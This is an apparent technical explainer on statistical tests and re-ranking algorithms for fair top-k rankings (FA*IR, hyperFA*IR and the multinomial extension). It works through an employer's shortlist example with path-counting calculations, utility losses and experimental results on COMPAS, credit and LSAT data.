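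The same simulation gives a *whole-list p-value*, which is the probability that a list from the null model has a smallest prefix p-value at least as low as the observed list's. Cartier van Dissel and colleagues call it a fairness score. The employer's list has its lowest hypergeometric p-value, 0.0286, at position 7, so its whole-list p-value is the share of random shuffles in which Z_10 is 0.0286 or less. This share is easier to interpret than 0.0286 because it already allows for all ten tests, so the employer can compare it directly with α and doesn't need an adjusted threshold.

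A single list usually needs fewer than 1.5 million shuffles. With ten thousand, the employer's whole-list p-value would be about 4%, plus or minus 0.4 percentage points, which is well below 10%.

### An exact method from genetics

The exact calculation is feasible, and it was published 18 years before hyperFA\*IR. In *Discovering Motifs in Ranked Lists of DNA Sequences* (2007), Eden, Lipson and colleagues looked for short DNA patterns that help a particular protein attach to DNA. They ranked DNA sequences by how strongly the protein binds to them and marked those that contain a given pattern. If the pattern helps the protein attach, marked sequences should be unusually common near the top, but nobody knows in advance how many sequences to count as the top. Their *minimum hypergeometric test* calculates a hypergeometric p-value at every possible cut-off, takes the smallest, and calculates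 how often a random order would produce a minimum at least as small.

This is the same test as hyperFA\*IR's with the group labels swapped. Eden and colleagues test for too many marked items, while hyperFA\*IR tests for too few protected candidates. These are equivalent if we mark the non-protected applicants, because having at most one protected applicant in the top 7 means having at least six non-protected ones. The original test covers every position in the list. Wagner added a setting, L, that restricts it to the first L positions, so L corresponds to k.

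The method, *path counting*, uses a grid with a column for each position j and a row for each possible number of protected candidates y. Each list is a path across the grid that moves one column at a time and goes up a row whenever the next candidate is protected. A cell is a failing cell if F_j(y) is at or below the threshold, and a list fails if its path enters one.

Let A(j, y) be the number of paths that reach a cell without having failed. Then A(0, 0) = 1, and for every later cell

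A(j, y) = 0 if F_j(y) is at or below the threshold,

A(j, y) = A(j − 1, y) + A(j − 1, y − 1) otherwise.

The first term counts paths on which a non-protected candidate takes place j, and the second counts those on which a protected candidate does. Impossible cells, such as those with a negative y, count as zero. After position k there are no more tests, so the remaining n − k places can be filled in any order. The number of passing lists is therefore

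Σ A(k, y) · C(n − k, n_p − y), summed over y.

Dividing by C(n, n_p), the total number of lists, gives the probability of passing.

The dependencies cause no difficulty because the odds at each position depend on earlier positions only through the number of protected candidates in them, not their order. If the first seven places include two protected candidates, the odds for the eighth are the same whichever places those two hold. Wagner's version stores probabilities instead of numbers of paths and weights each step by the relevant group's share of the remaining pool. With fixed weights p and 1 − p, the same recursion gives the binomial result, so one short program can replace both FA\*IR's block calculation and hyperFA\*IR's simulation.

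Using the grid greatly reduces the computation. Wagner's example, a list of 100 items with 20 marked, has about 5.4 × 10²⁰ possible orders but only 1,701 grid cells. The 100-candidate pool in the hyperFA\*IR paper, with 30 protected, needs 2,201 cells, while simulating it to an error of 0.001 means going through 1.5 million lists of 100 places each.

Geneticists need exact results partly because they test so many patterns that only extremely small p-values are convincing, and simulation estimates those poorly. To check for false alarms, Eden and colleagues tested more than 100,000 patterns on each of five shuffled lists of 400 DNA sequences. After correcting for the number of patterns, they found none with a p-value below 0.001. Three other pattern-finding programs reported patterns in the same shuffled data.

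The method is still in use and is fast enough for large datasets. Wagner's version is available as an open-source Python package, xlmhg, and the *Statistical Background* section of its documentation explains the algorithm. *Inferring single-cell and spatial microRNA activity from transcriptomics data* (Herbst, Mandel-Gutfreund and colleagues, 2025) uses the package to study microRNAs, small molecules that suppress particular genes. One analysis tested 706 microRNAs at 2,264 spots in a tissue sample, with about 6,000 genes ranked at each spot. These roughly 1.6 million tests took 22 minutes on a 16-core machine, so computing time is not a concern for an employer with one list of 20 applicants.

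### Does the employer's list pass?

We find the whole-list p-value by counting paths, with the threshold set to the list's lowest prefix p-value, 0.0286. Each cell in the table shows the number of paths that reach it. Bracketed numbers are paths that fail there and go no further. We omit the rows for four or more protected applicants because they contain no failing cells.

| Protected so far | j = 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
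|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | (1) | | | | | |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | (5) | | | |
| 2 | | 1 | 3 | 6 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 20 | 20 | (20) |
| 3 | | | 1 | 4 | 10 | 20 | 35 | 55 | 75 | 95 |

Each number is the sum of the previous column's numbers for the same count of protected applicants and for one fewer. For example, 20 paths reach two protected applicants at position 7, of which 15 already had two at position 6 and 5 had one.

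One path fails at position 5, with no protected applicants in the first five places. The ten protected applicants can then occupy any 10 of the remaining 15 places, which gives 3,003 complete lists. Each of the five paths that fail at position 7 has 715 possible endings, for 3,575 lists. Each of the 20 paths that fail at position 10 has 45 endings, for 900 lists. The total is 7,478 of the 184,756 possible lists, so the whole-list p-value is 4.0%. The employer's list fails at α = 0.1 and would also fail at 0.05.

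Under the binomial model, the list's lowest prefix p-value is 0.0625, at positions 4 and 7. Of the 1,024 sequences, 64 first reach a p-value that low at position 4, 32 at position 7 and 18 at position 10. The whole-list p-value is therefore 114/1,024, or 11.1%, so the list passes at α = 0.1.

The two models therefore give different results for the same list. The hypergeometric result applies here because the employer will interview half of a known pool.

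Eden and colleagues also derived a quick upper limit on the whole-list p-value that avoids path counting. The limit is the smallest prefix p-value multiplied by the number of marked items. Here it is 10 × 0.0286 = 0.286, which is too high to settle whether the list passes.

Path counting also gives the adjusted threshold. Only the possible prefix p-values need trying, starting with the largest one below 0.1.

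| Hypergeometric threshold | Minimum counts, positions 1 to 10 | Fair lists rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0894 | 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4 | 15.5% |
| 0.0849 | 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3 | 12.4% |
| 0.0704 | 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3 | 9.9% |
| 0.0433 | 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3 | 7.5% |

The third table is the strictest that rejects no more than 10% of the 184,756 possible lists; it rejects 18,326. It requires one fewer protected applicant at position 8 and at position 10 than the unadjusted table does. The employer's list meets these two lower minimums but still has one protected applicant too few at each of positions 4, 6, 7 and 9.

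### When a p-value equals the threshold

The steps between tables cause a small error in hyperFA\*IR too. Any threshold from 0.0704 up to, but not including, 0.0849 rejects 9.9% of the employer's fair lists, while a threshold of exactly 0.0849 rejects 12.4%. Cartier van Dissel and colleagues define α_c as the upper limit of the thresholds that keep to α, which is 0.0849 here. They then reject any prefix whose p-value is at or below α_c, so the test uses 0.0849 itself as the threshold and rejects more fair lists than α allows.

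The simulation gives the same value, 0.0849. Only 9.9% of shuffles have a smallest p-value of 0.0704 or less, so the p-value a tenth of the way up the sorted results is the next possible one. A simulation with 1.5 million shuffles gives 0.0849 almost every time, but one with 10,000 would give the stricter threshold of 0.0704 in about 40% of runs by chance, so two employers with identical pools could use different tables.

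The error affects lists such as N N N P N P N N P P. The lowest p-value in this list is 0.0849, at position 8, where it has two protected applicants. The list fails at the simulated threshold, although its whole-list p-value is 12.4% and the employer meant to reject only at 10% or below. Yet hyperFA\*IR's re-ranking step would leave the list unchanged, because it builds its minimum-count table with a function that lets a prefix exactly at the threshold pass.

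Comparing the whole-list p-value with α avoids these problems. At most 10% of fair lists have a whole-list p-value of 10% or less, however uneven the steps are. For the employer, this rule rejects 9.9% of fair lists under the hypergeometric model and 7.5% under the binomial. Anyone who also needs a minimum-count table, for instance to reorder a list, can use the strictest table whose exact rejection rate is at most α.

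### What testing every position costs

A stricter threshold makes the test less sensitive at any particular position. The list P N N N P N N P N N has three protected applicants in its top 10, like the employer's, but spaces them evenly. Its lowest p-value is 0.089, at position 10. An employer who had planned to test only the top 10 at α = 0.1 would reject this list. Its whole-list p-value is 0.155, so it passes at the same α when all ten positions are tested.

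Which test to use depends on how the order is used. If all ten people get the same interview regardless of rank, only the group's total among the ten matters, and also testing the nine earlier positions weakens the test for no benefit. If interviews follow the order of the list and may stop early, the earlier positions matter too.

The employer also has to choose k before looking at the list. If the test covered all 20 positions, a lowest p-value of 0.0286 would give a whole-list p-value of 6.6% instead of 4.0%, because a random shuffle would have more chances to produce a p-value that low.

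A low whole-list p-value can come from different patterns. In simulations of the minimum hypergeometric test, Wagner used lists of 1,000 items with 100 marked, placing six of the marked items at random in the top 20 and the other 94 in random places. More than half of these lists had a p-value below 0.01. Lists of 10,000 items with 500 marked gave highly significant results because of a mild excess of marked items spread over the whole first half. An employer whose list fails should therefore look at where the lowest p-value occurs and how many people are missing there.

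## How does FA*IR reorder a list that fails?

The employer's list fails the hypergeometric test at α = 0.1 because its top 4, 6, 7 and 9 each have one protected applicant too few. FA\*IR repairs it by moving three protected applicants up by one or two places. The same ten people still get interviews, and four non-protected applicants drop one place each.

### Filling the list place by place

Let N1, N2 and so on be the non-protected applicants from highest score to lowest, and P1, P2 and P3 the protected applicants in the same order. Like the coin-toss process, FA\*IR fills a new list from two queues, one for each group in score order. At each place, it checks the minimum-count table instead of tossing a coin. If the table requires one more protected candidate than the list has so far, the place goes to the next person in the protected queue. Otherwise it goes to the higher-scoring of the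 two people at the front of the queues, or to the protected candidate if they tie.

The table below uses the adjusted hypergeometric minimums from the previous section, which reject 9.9% of fair lists. The scores are invented.

| Place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original list | N1 | N2 | N3 | N4 | P1 | N5 | N6 | P2 | N7 | P3 |
| Score | 95 | 93 | 90 | 88 | 84 | 83 | 80 | 77 | 75 | 70 |
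| Minimum count | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Reordered list | N1 | N2 | N3 | P1 | N4 | P2 | N5 | N6 | P3 | N7 |
| Score | 95 | 93 | 90 | 84 | 88 | 77 | 83 | 80 | 70 | 75 |

The three highest scorers take the first three places because the table requires no protected applicants in the top 3. The top 4 must contain one, so P1 takes fourth place, and N4 comes fifth. The top 6 must contain two, so P2 takes sixth place, ahead of N5 and N6, who come seventh and eighth. P3 takes ninth place because the top 9 must contain three protected applicants, and N7 comes tenth.

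The whole-list p-value rises from 4.0% to 12.4%, so the new list passes. If the employer interviews all ten people regardless of order, the reordering makes no difference to any of them.

The binomial model gives a different result. Its table with a 7.5% false rejection rate leaves the list unchanged. The table with an 11.1% rate, which the 2020 search would select, moves only P1 and P2 up, and N4 and N6 each drop one place.

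FA\*IR's running time grows in proportion to n + k log k. The n term comes from reading all n candidates, and the k log k term comes from sorting queues of up to k people each. When a job site chooses 100 profiles from a million, reading the million profiles takes nearly all the time.

Cartier van Dissel and colleagues use the same method in hyperFA\*IR, with hypergeometric minimums. Their version goes down the existing list and doesn't need the scores. Wherever the count of protected people is too low, it moves the next protected person up to that place and shifts everyone in between down one. If the original list is in score order, the result is the same as with two queues. The published version checks all n places, so an employer whose table covers only the first ten should stop there.

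### What the reordering costs each person

Any reordering ranks some people below others with lower scores. Zehlike and colleagues measure this cost by comparing each candidate with the lowest-scoring person ranked above them. If q_i is the candidate's score and q_min is that lowest score, then

utility(i) = q_min − q_i if q_min is less than q_i, and 0 otherwise.

Zero is the best possible value, and a negative value is a loss. Everyone in the list counts as ranked above anyone left out. *Selection utility* is the lowest value among the people left out, and *ordering utility* is the lowest among the people in the list.

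In the employer's reordered list, N4 loses 4 points by ranking below P1. N5 loses 6 and N6 loses 3 by ranking below P2, and N7 loses 5 by ranking below P3. The ordering utility is −6 because the largest of these losses is 6. The selection utility is 0 because nobody left out scores higher than anyone chosen.

That would change if the top 10 had to include four protected applicants, as the unadjusted hypergeometric table requires. Suppose P4 scores 66. P4 would take tenth place and N7, with a score of 75, would lose the interview, so the selection utility would be −9. P3 would also move up to eighth place, ahead of N6, and the ordering utility would fall to −10.

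Zehlike and colleagues use these measures to define the *Fair Top-k Ranking problem*, which is to find a list of k people that keeps each group in score order and meets the minimum count at every position. Among such lists, the solution must have the highest selection utility, with ties broken by the highest ordering utility.

More common measures add up scores instead. In their survey, Zehlike and colleagues describe a plain total for the top k and a discounted total that divides each score by log₂(i + 1), where i is the person's place. For the employer, the reordering leaves the plain total unchanged and lowers the discounted total by 0.1%. Neither total shows that N5 now ranks below someone with six fewer points. But the worst loss doesn't measure how many people lose, since it would still be −6 if N5 were the only one.

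In their 2022 article, Zehlike and colleagues describe this kind of loss as a measure of individual unfairness. That interpretation depends on the scores being accurate. If the employer's scoring underrates protected applicants by six points, then P2 and N5 are equally qualified and N5 has lost nothing.

### Why no valid list costs anyone less

FA\*IR's list is the best solution to this problem because no list that meets the table's requirements can make the largest loss, N5's, any smaller. The table requires two protected applicants in the top 6, and each group stays in score order, so P2 must be one of them. At most four places remain for non-protected applicants, and N1 to N4 come before N5. Every valid list therefore ranks P2 above N5, and N5's loss is at least six points.

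The same argument covers everyone. FA\*IR never puts a protected candidate below a lower-scoring non-protected one, so only non-protected candidates can rank below someone with a lower score. Let X be any candidate who does, and let P_t, the t-th protected candidate, be the lowest-scoring person above X, in place j. FA\*IR put P_t above X only because the table required t protected candidates in the top j. In any other valid list, the top j must also include P_t, and it has room for at most j − t non-protected candidates. FA\*IR gave those places to people who come before X, so X can't be among them. X therefore ranks below P_t in every valid list.

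If FA\*IR leaves X out entirely, P_t is the last protected candidate in its list. The list then contains exactly the minimum number of protected candidates for the top k. No valid list can hold more non-protected candidates, so every valid list leaves X out too.

This proof shows that each person's loss is as small as possible, which is slightly stronger than the result of Zehlike and colleagues, who show this only for the largest losses.

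The result also holds for discounted totals. *Ranking with Fairness Constraints* (Celis, Straszak and Vishnoi, 2017) studies lists with a maximum count for each group in each prefix. With two groups, requiring at least m(j) protected candidates in the first j places is the same as allowing at most j − m(j) others. The paper proves that giving each place to the best person the limits allow produces the highest total value, provided that a higher place is worth more and that putting the better of two people in the higher of two places never lowers the total. The employer would therefore get the same list with either measure. The paper takes the limits as given, whereas FA\*IR derives them from a statistical test.

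### Who moves down

These guarantees depend on keeping each group in score order, and that rule makes the losses fall on a few people. In the employer's list, N4 to N7 all move down, while N1, N2 and N3 do not.

García-Soriano and Bonchi, who also co-wrote the FA\*IR paper, object to this in *Maxmin-Fair Ranking* (2021). In their example, there are four men and four women, and the top 3 and every longer prefix must be at least half women, rounding down. The valid list closest to score order moves the man in fourth place down one place and the man in fifth down two. The two highest-scoring men keep their places. The other two might accept the rule and still ask why only they should move down.

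García-Soriano and Bonchi choose among several valid lists by lottery, setting the probabilities to help whoever would lose most on average. In the example, each of the four men then loses three quarters of a place on average. This suits a job site that runs the same search many times, because the losses even out. In a single admissions round, the lottery equalises only the chances, and someone still loses more places than the others. The lottery also breaks score order within groups. The man with the fifth-highest score, 0.73, comes first in 3 draws out of 16, ahead of a man who scored 0.97.

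In *On the Problem of Underranking in Group-Fair Ranking*, Gorantla, Deshpande and Louis (2020) measure how far people fall relative to where they started. A list has an *underranking* of γ if nobody's new place is more than γ times their old one. N4's move from fourth to fifth place gives the employer's list an underranking of 1.25. Gorantla and colleagues write that methods that set minimums for prefixes have no theoretical guarantee on underranking.

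For a 50% target and any α_c below 0.5, however, FA\*IR can at most double anyone's rank number. The table never requires protected applicants to fill more than half of a prefix, and FA\*IR puts no more of them above a displaced person than the table requires. If someone falls to place j, non-protected applicants, including that person, therefore hold at least half of the first j places. The others were already ahead of that person in the original list, so the person's original rank number was at least j/2. Gorantla and colleagues prove that any method reserving half of each block of places must sometimes double someone's rank number.

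Their own method sets limits for every run of consecutive places, so the list stays balanced if people near the top withdraw. A prefix rule can't ensure this. If P1 withdraws from the employer's reordered list, the first four interviews all go to non-protected applicants again, and the employer has to test and reorder the remaining list.

### When there are too few protected candidates

FA\*IR always works if each group has at least k members. With fewer protected candidates, it may run out of people to promote. Zehlike and colleagues note that the beginning of the list will then meet the minimums, but the end may not.

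Suppose only 2 of 20 applicants are women and the employer sets a target of 40%. At a threshold of 0.1, the binomial table requires one woman in the top 5, two in the top 9 and three in the top 12. FA\*IR can meet the minimums down to position 11, but position 12 requires a third woman and there isn't one. The printed algorithm leaves out the check for this case, so a programmer has to decide whether to stop with an error or carry on with a list that fails.

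This can't happen when the target equals the protected group's share of the pool and the threshold is below 0.5, because the binomial minimum then never exceeds the expected count rounded up, which is at most n_p. The hypergeometric minimum never exceeds n_p at any threshold, because a random draw from the pool can't contain more protected people than the pool does. The risk comes from targets that aren't based on the pool's makeup. Running out of non-protected candidates is harmless, because protected candidates can fill the remaining places without breaking any minimum.

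LinkedIn's reordering methods similarly assume that there are enough candidates with each attribute, but *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems with Application to LinkedIn Talent Search* (2019) warns that search systems may not always have them.

Software can also create a shortage by retrieving too few results. *FAIRSEARCH* (Zehlike, Sühr and colleagues, 2020) presents a plugin that adds FA\*IR to the search engine Elasticsearch and stores each minimum-count table for later searches. In one of the paper's examples, a XING search for "economist", the first ten results contain one woman, in first place. A 50% target requires a second woman by seventh place and a third by ninth, so FA\*IR has to move two women up from below tenth place, which pushes two men out of the top ten. The paper's sample request, however, reorders only as many results as it shows. If both numbers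 were ten, the plugin would have only one woman to place. An engineer who wants ten balanced results therefore needs to retrieve more than ten.

### A smaller α requires less

A smaller α makes FA\*IR's fairness rule more lenient, because the test then requires stronger evidence to call a list unfair and so allows larger shortfalls. This differs from most uses of hypothesis tests, where a smaller α is considered stricter because it makes an effect harder to claim.

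The next table shows what happens to the employer's list at four values of α. Each row uses the strictest hypergeometric table that rejects no more than α of fair lists.

| α | Minimum counts, positions 1 to 10 | Effect on the employer's list |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3 | No change |
| 0.05 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3 | N6 drops one place |
| 0.10 | 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3 | N4, N5, N6 and N7 drop one place each |
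| 0.20 | 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4 | N7 loses the interview to P4, and N3 to N6 move down |

The employer's original list just passes at α = 0.04, since its whole-list p-value is 4.05%. An employer who lowers α from 0.1 to 0.04, hoping to be more rigorous, would therefore leave this list uncorrected.

The minimums in the first row are the same as those in the binomial table with 7.5% false rejections. For this pool, an employer who uses the binomial model at α = 0.1 requires no more than one who uses the hypergeometric model at α = 0.04. Only 2.8% of random shuffles fail to meet these minimums.

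### Shortfalls add up over many lists

A repaired list only has to include the minimum number of protected applicants that the test accepts as consistent with chance. The employer's reordered top 10 still has three protected applicants, while a random shuffle would put five there on average. A single list like this is not unusual, because 8.9% of shuffles put three or fewer in the top 10.

Now suppose the employer recruits 100 times, each time from a new pool of 10 protected and 10 non-protected applicants. Protected applicants always score so low that they get only the minimum number of places the table requires. After reordering, every list passes with three protected applicants in the top 10, so protected applicants get 300 of the 1,000 interviews. Random shuffles would give them 500 on average, with a standard deviation of about 11. The shortfall is about 17 standard deviations, far too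 large to attribute to chance.

After only two lists, the pattern is already unlikely to be chance, since two random shuffles give protected applicants six or fewer of the 20 interviews only 1.4% of the time. The table requires no protected applicants in the first three places, so non-protected applicants could take all 300 of those places across the 100 lists.

This shortfall comes from the scores, not from FA\*IR. If the rankings were like random shuffles, lists with six or seven protected applicants would balance those with three or four, and FA\*IR would leave them unchanged. But when the scores favour one group every time, FA\*IR reduces the imbalance in each list only until chance could plausibly explain that list.

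Raising α is a poor remedy. To guarantee five protected applicants in the top 10, the employer would need a table that also requires one in the top 2, two in the top 4 and so on. That table rejects 55% of random shuffles, so α would have to be at least 0.55. Such a table is a quota, and calling it a test for unfairness would be misleading.

A better check also tests the total count across all the lists. The employer could also vary the lists. *Sampling Ex-Post Group-Fair Rankings* (2022) proposes drawing lists at random so that each place, including the first, goes to the protected group in a large enough share of them. In its experiments, a method that always returns the same list achieved a very high discounted total but put very few protected people near the top.

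## What changes with several protected groups or a quota?

With two or more protected groups, one minimum count per position is not enough, because a list can have too few candidates from one group and plenty from another. FA\*IR's 2022 extension replaces the table of minimum counts with a tree of permitted combinations of group counts, and many different lists can satisfy the tree. If a quota differs from the group's share of the pool, the test needs a different null model, and hyperFA\*IR uses one that gives protected candidates extra weight in the draw.

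### Why separate tests and merged groups fail

Zehlike and colleagues (2022) give an example with ten credit applicants. Young white applicants and old black applicants are the two protected groups, each with a target of 30%, and old white applicants are not protected. Ranked by credit score, the first eight are old white applicants, the ninth is an old black applicant and the tenth is a young white applicant.

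One option is to run FA\*IR for each group in turn. With a target of 30% and an unadjusted threshold of 0.1, the top 7 must include at least one member of the group. A run for young white applicants moves one of them up to seventh place. It treats the old black applicant as non-protected, who drops from ninth to tenth as a result. A second run, for old black applicants, would move that applicant up to seventh and push the young white applicant down to eighth, so the list would again fail the test for young white applicants.

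A program could meet both minimums by putting the two applicants sixth and seventh. But separate tests can miss a shortage that affects both groups. If the first six places all go to old white applicants, each protected group passes its own test, with a p-value of 0.7⁶, or 0.118. Yet the two groups together should get 60% of places, so the probability that neither appears in the top six is 0.4⁶, or 0.004.

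The other option is to merge the groups and set a target of 60%. The ranking must then include at least one protected applicant in the top 3, two in the top 5, three in the top 7 and four in the top 9. FA\*IR fills these places with protected applicants in order of score. In the example, old black applicants score higher than young white ones, so they take third, fifth and seventh place, and the first young white applicant comes ninth. If the scores underrate young people more than black people, merging the groups leaves that difference uncorrected.

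### The joint test and the tree of permitted counts

The extension, multinomial FA\*IR, tests all the groups together. Its null model rolls a die for each place, with one side per group. Suppose there are two protected groups with targets p₁ and p₂, which leaves p₀ = 1 − p₁ − p₂ for everyone else. The probability that the top j contains exactly a members of the first group and b of the second is

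j!/(a! b! c!) · p₁^a · p₂^b · p₀^c, where c = j − a − b.

The p-value adds up these probabilities for every case in which neither group exceeds its observed count:

F_j(y₁, y₂) = P(Y₁ ≤ y₁ and Y₂ ≤ y₂).

A list passes if the joint p-value is above the adjusted threshold at every position up to k. The joint p-value can't be larger than either group's own binomial p-value, because it is the probability that both groups' counts are as low as observed or lower. A list that passes the joint test therefore also passes each separate test at the same threshold.

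The calculation is simplest when both targets are one third, since every sequence of die rolls is then equally likely. Suppose the top 4 contains one member of the first group and none of the second. Of the 81 possible sequences, one has no protected candidates and four have one member of the first group and none of the second. The p-value is 5/81, or 0.062, so the list fails at a threshold of 0.1. A list with two members of the first group passes with a p-value of 11/81, or 0.136, and a list with one member of each group passes with 21/81, or 0.259.

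Zehlike and colleagues store the permitted combinations in a tree, the *mTree*. Each level corresponds to a position in the list, and each node gives a minimum for every protected group. A list has to meet all the minimums in at least one node at each level. The table shows the least demanding nodes for the first six positions, with the first group's minimum listed first in each pair.

| Position | Threshold 0.1 | Adjusted threshold for six positions |
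|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| 3 | (1, 0) or (0, 1) | (1, 0) or (0, 1) |
| 4 | (2, 0), (1, 1) or (0, 2) | (1, 0) or (0, 1) |
| 5 | (3, 0), (1, 1) or (0, 3) | (2, 0), (1, 1) or (0, 2) |
| 6 | (2, 1) or (1, 2) | (3, 0), (1, 1) or (0, 3) |
| Fair lists rejected | 26.5% | 8.6% |

Extra members of one group can make up for a shortage in the other only up to a point. At a threshold of 0.1, the top 6 must include someone from each group. The probability that six rolls produce nobody from the second group is (2/3)⁶, or 0.088, which is below the threshold, so a top 6 without that group fails however many members of the first group it contains.

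### Adjusting the threshold

False rejections add up faster with more protected groups. In this example, testing six positions at a significance level of 0.1 rejects 26.5% of fair lists, compared with 8.8% when there is only one protected group with a target of one third.

Zehlike and colleagues again search for the adjusted threshold by trial, but they found no way to calculate each trial's rejection rate analytically. Their program instead estimates the rate by generating 10,000 fair lists with rolls of the die and counting how many fail.

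We can still calculate this exactly by extending path counting so that each cell records the number of people from every protected group. The table's last column comes from this calculation. Any threshold from 0.037 to just under 0.058 rejects 63 of the 729 possible sequences (8.6%), and the next stricter tree rejects 13.9%. With 100 positions, the grid has about 177,000 cells for two protected groups, which a computer can handle easily, but about 26 billion for six.

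Simulation also becomes slow as groups are added. Zehlike and colleagues report that an adjusted tree for 100 positions and six protected groups takes several weeks to compute. An organisation can save the tree and reuse it, as with FA\*IR's tables.

The simulated threshold is also slightly inaccurate. In a test with one protected group, the original FA\*IR left the list unchanged, while the multinomial version moved one person down 17 places. Zehlike and colleagues therefore recommend the original version when there is only one protected group.

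### Why there is no longer one best list

With one protected group, the minimum-count table determines which group gets each required place, and FA\*IR's list has the smallest possible losses. With several, the tree often leaves a choice of group. In the example above, third place must go to a protected candidate if neither of the first two places did, but that candidate can come from either protected group.

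Multinomial FA\*IR picks the node with the higher p-value and breaks ties at random. With equal targets, the choice of group for third place is therefore random, and two runs on the same applicants can produce different lists. If the first group gets third place and the threshold is 0.1, fourth place goes to the second group, because one member of each group has a higher p-value than two members of the first.

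The program could instead give the place to whichever protected candidate has the higher score. Zehlike and colleagues reject this because it assumes that scores are comparable between groups. If an employer's scores underrate black women more than white women, choosing by score would give white women most of the places reserved for protected candidates. The drawback of their rule is that a protected candidate can rank below a lower-scoring member of another protected group.

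### What the experiments found

Zehlike and colleagues tested the method on three datasets. The first comes from COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict reoffending, and they ranked its defendants from lowest to highest risk. The other two contain German credit ratings and scores from the US law school admission test (LSAT). In the results below, each group's target is its share of the pool and α is 0.1. The loss is the percentage reduction in the list's discounted total score.

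| Data | Protected groups and their share of the pool | Places filled | Cost, groups kept separate | Cost, groups merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, by race | People of colour 66% | 1,500 of 6,173 | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| COMPAS, by age | Aged 25 to 45 57%, under 25 22% | 500 of 6,173 | 3.5% | 0.1% |
| COMPAS, by age, race and sex | Under 25: men of colour 13%, women of colour 3%, white women 1% | 300 of 6,173 | 1.8% | 1.9% |
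| German credit | Five groups by sex and age, 3% to 22% each | 50 of 1,000 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LSAT | White women 35%, women of colour 8%, men of colour 8% | 300 of about 21,000 | 0.5% | 0.1% |

Merging the groups often reduces ranking utility less because it changes the ranking less. In the COMPAS age experiment, nobody under 25 was in the top 500 by score, and this was still true after the merged version was applied. In the credit experiment, the original list passed the merged version's test and was left unchanged. The multinomial version increased the visibility of all five protected groups in that experiment, though only slightly for two of them.

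The difference is clearest in the third COMPAS test, when all three groups have a target of 25%. The researchers measured each group's *exposure*, which weights a person in place i by 1/log₂(i + 1). The multinomial version gave each group between 10.2 and 10.3. Merging the groups gave young men of colour 22.8, young women of colour 6.4 and young white women 2.2. Meeting the targets reduced the discounted total by 18% with separate groups and 15% with merged ones, a large loss that arose because young white women were only 1.2% of the pool.

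In the COMPAS race test, the total fell by only 0.4%, but the non-protected person with the largest score-based loss dropped 387 places.

The researchers also compared their method with the Continuous Fairness Algorithm, which shifts every group's scores towards a common distribution. In the COMPAS age test, that algorithm kept only one non-protected person in the top 500 and removed the one who had ranked third by score. This broke the score order within the group, probably because the algorithm handles near-ties badly. In the credit test, it reduced the exposure of three of the five protected groups. It did better on the LSAT data, where its loss was 0.1%, compared with 0.5% for multinomial FA\*IR.

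All these loss figures come from adding up scores from different groups as if the scores were comparable, an assumption Zehlike and colleagues reject when they choose between fair lists.

### When people belong to several groups

The die has one side per group, so each person must belong to exactly one group. Zehlike and colleagues ensure this by combining attributes. In the third COMPAS test, three age bands, two racial categories and two sexes produce 12 groups, and the researchers treated the three with the lowest average exposure as protected.

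Law school data show why combinations of protected attributes matter. Pastor and Bonchi (2024), in *Intersectional fair ranking via subgroup divergence*, compare groups' LSAT scores with the overall average. Women as a whole score 0.5 points below it, but white women score 0.5 above it and African-American women 7.7 below. African-American men score 6.8 below. A minimum quota for women would therefore help white women, who already score above average, and could push African-American men further down the ranking.

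*Judiciously Reducing Sub-group Comparisons for Learning Intersectional Fair Representations* (Rus, Yates and de Rijke, 2026) points out that the number of groups multiplies with each added attribute and that many of them become very small. Five yes-or-no attributes make 32 groups. We can learn little about the smallest groups from a test. If three of an employer's 20 applicants belong to a group and none reaches the top 10, the hypergeometric p-value is 0.105, so the list passes even a single test at the 0.1 level. In the COMPAS data, a single binomial test for young white women at the same level can't fail a list before position 191, even if the list contains none of them.

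Testing each group separately requires another correction. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) describes the simplest one, Bonferroni's, which divides α by the number of tests, and recommends it for groups with independent membership. The correction's guarantee also holds for overlapping groups. Applying it can change the result for the employer's original list of 20 applicants, which has a whole-list p-value of 4.0%. At α = 0.1, the list fails if the employer tests one or two groups but passes if it tests three, because each test then has a cut-off of 3.3%.

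Someone also has to decide which groups to protect and what their targets should be. Pastor and Bonchi avoid this by searching the data for groups whose average score is significantly below the overall average, then reordering the list to help the worst-off group. The groups can overlap, but the method ignores any below a chosen size. It also assumes that ability is spread evenly across all groups, so it treats any significant gap in scores as a disadvantage to correct.

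Rus and colleagues note a broader criticism that treating intersectionality as a list of subgroups leaves out the social context and power imbalances behind disadvantage. They still use subgroups as a starting point.

### Several groups in a finite pool

The published version of hyperFA\*IR handles only two groups, one protected and one not. Cartier van Dissel and colleagues leave cases with more groups to future work. According to the Complexity Science Hub's announcement, which mentions a visualisation from April 2026, they are still working on a model for those cases.

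A multidimensional hypergeometric test can handle more than two categories. Eden and colleagues used one in 2007 to distinguish DNA sequences with no copies of a pattern, one copy, two copies and so on.

An employer could also adapt hyperFA\*IR's simulation by shuffling the applicants with all their attributes attached and recording the lowest prefix p-value across all groups in each shuffle. The whole-list p-value would then account for testing every position and group. The groups can overlap, since a black woman counts in both groups wherever the shuffle puts her. But this procedure tests each group separately, so it could miss a joint shortage like the one in the credit example.

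### Setting a target above the pool's share

For hyperFA\*IR's weighted draws, let p be the protected group's share of the pool, n_p/n, and ρ the target.

Cartier van Dissel and colleagues give each protected candidate a weight of ω and everyone else a weight of 1. The probability of drawing someone is that person's share of the total weight still in the pool. If y_j protected candidates are in the first j places, the next place goes to a protected candidate with probability

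ω(n_p − y_j) / [ω(n_p − y_j) + (n − n_p) − (j − y_j)].

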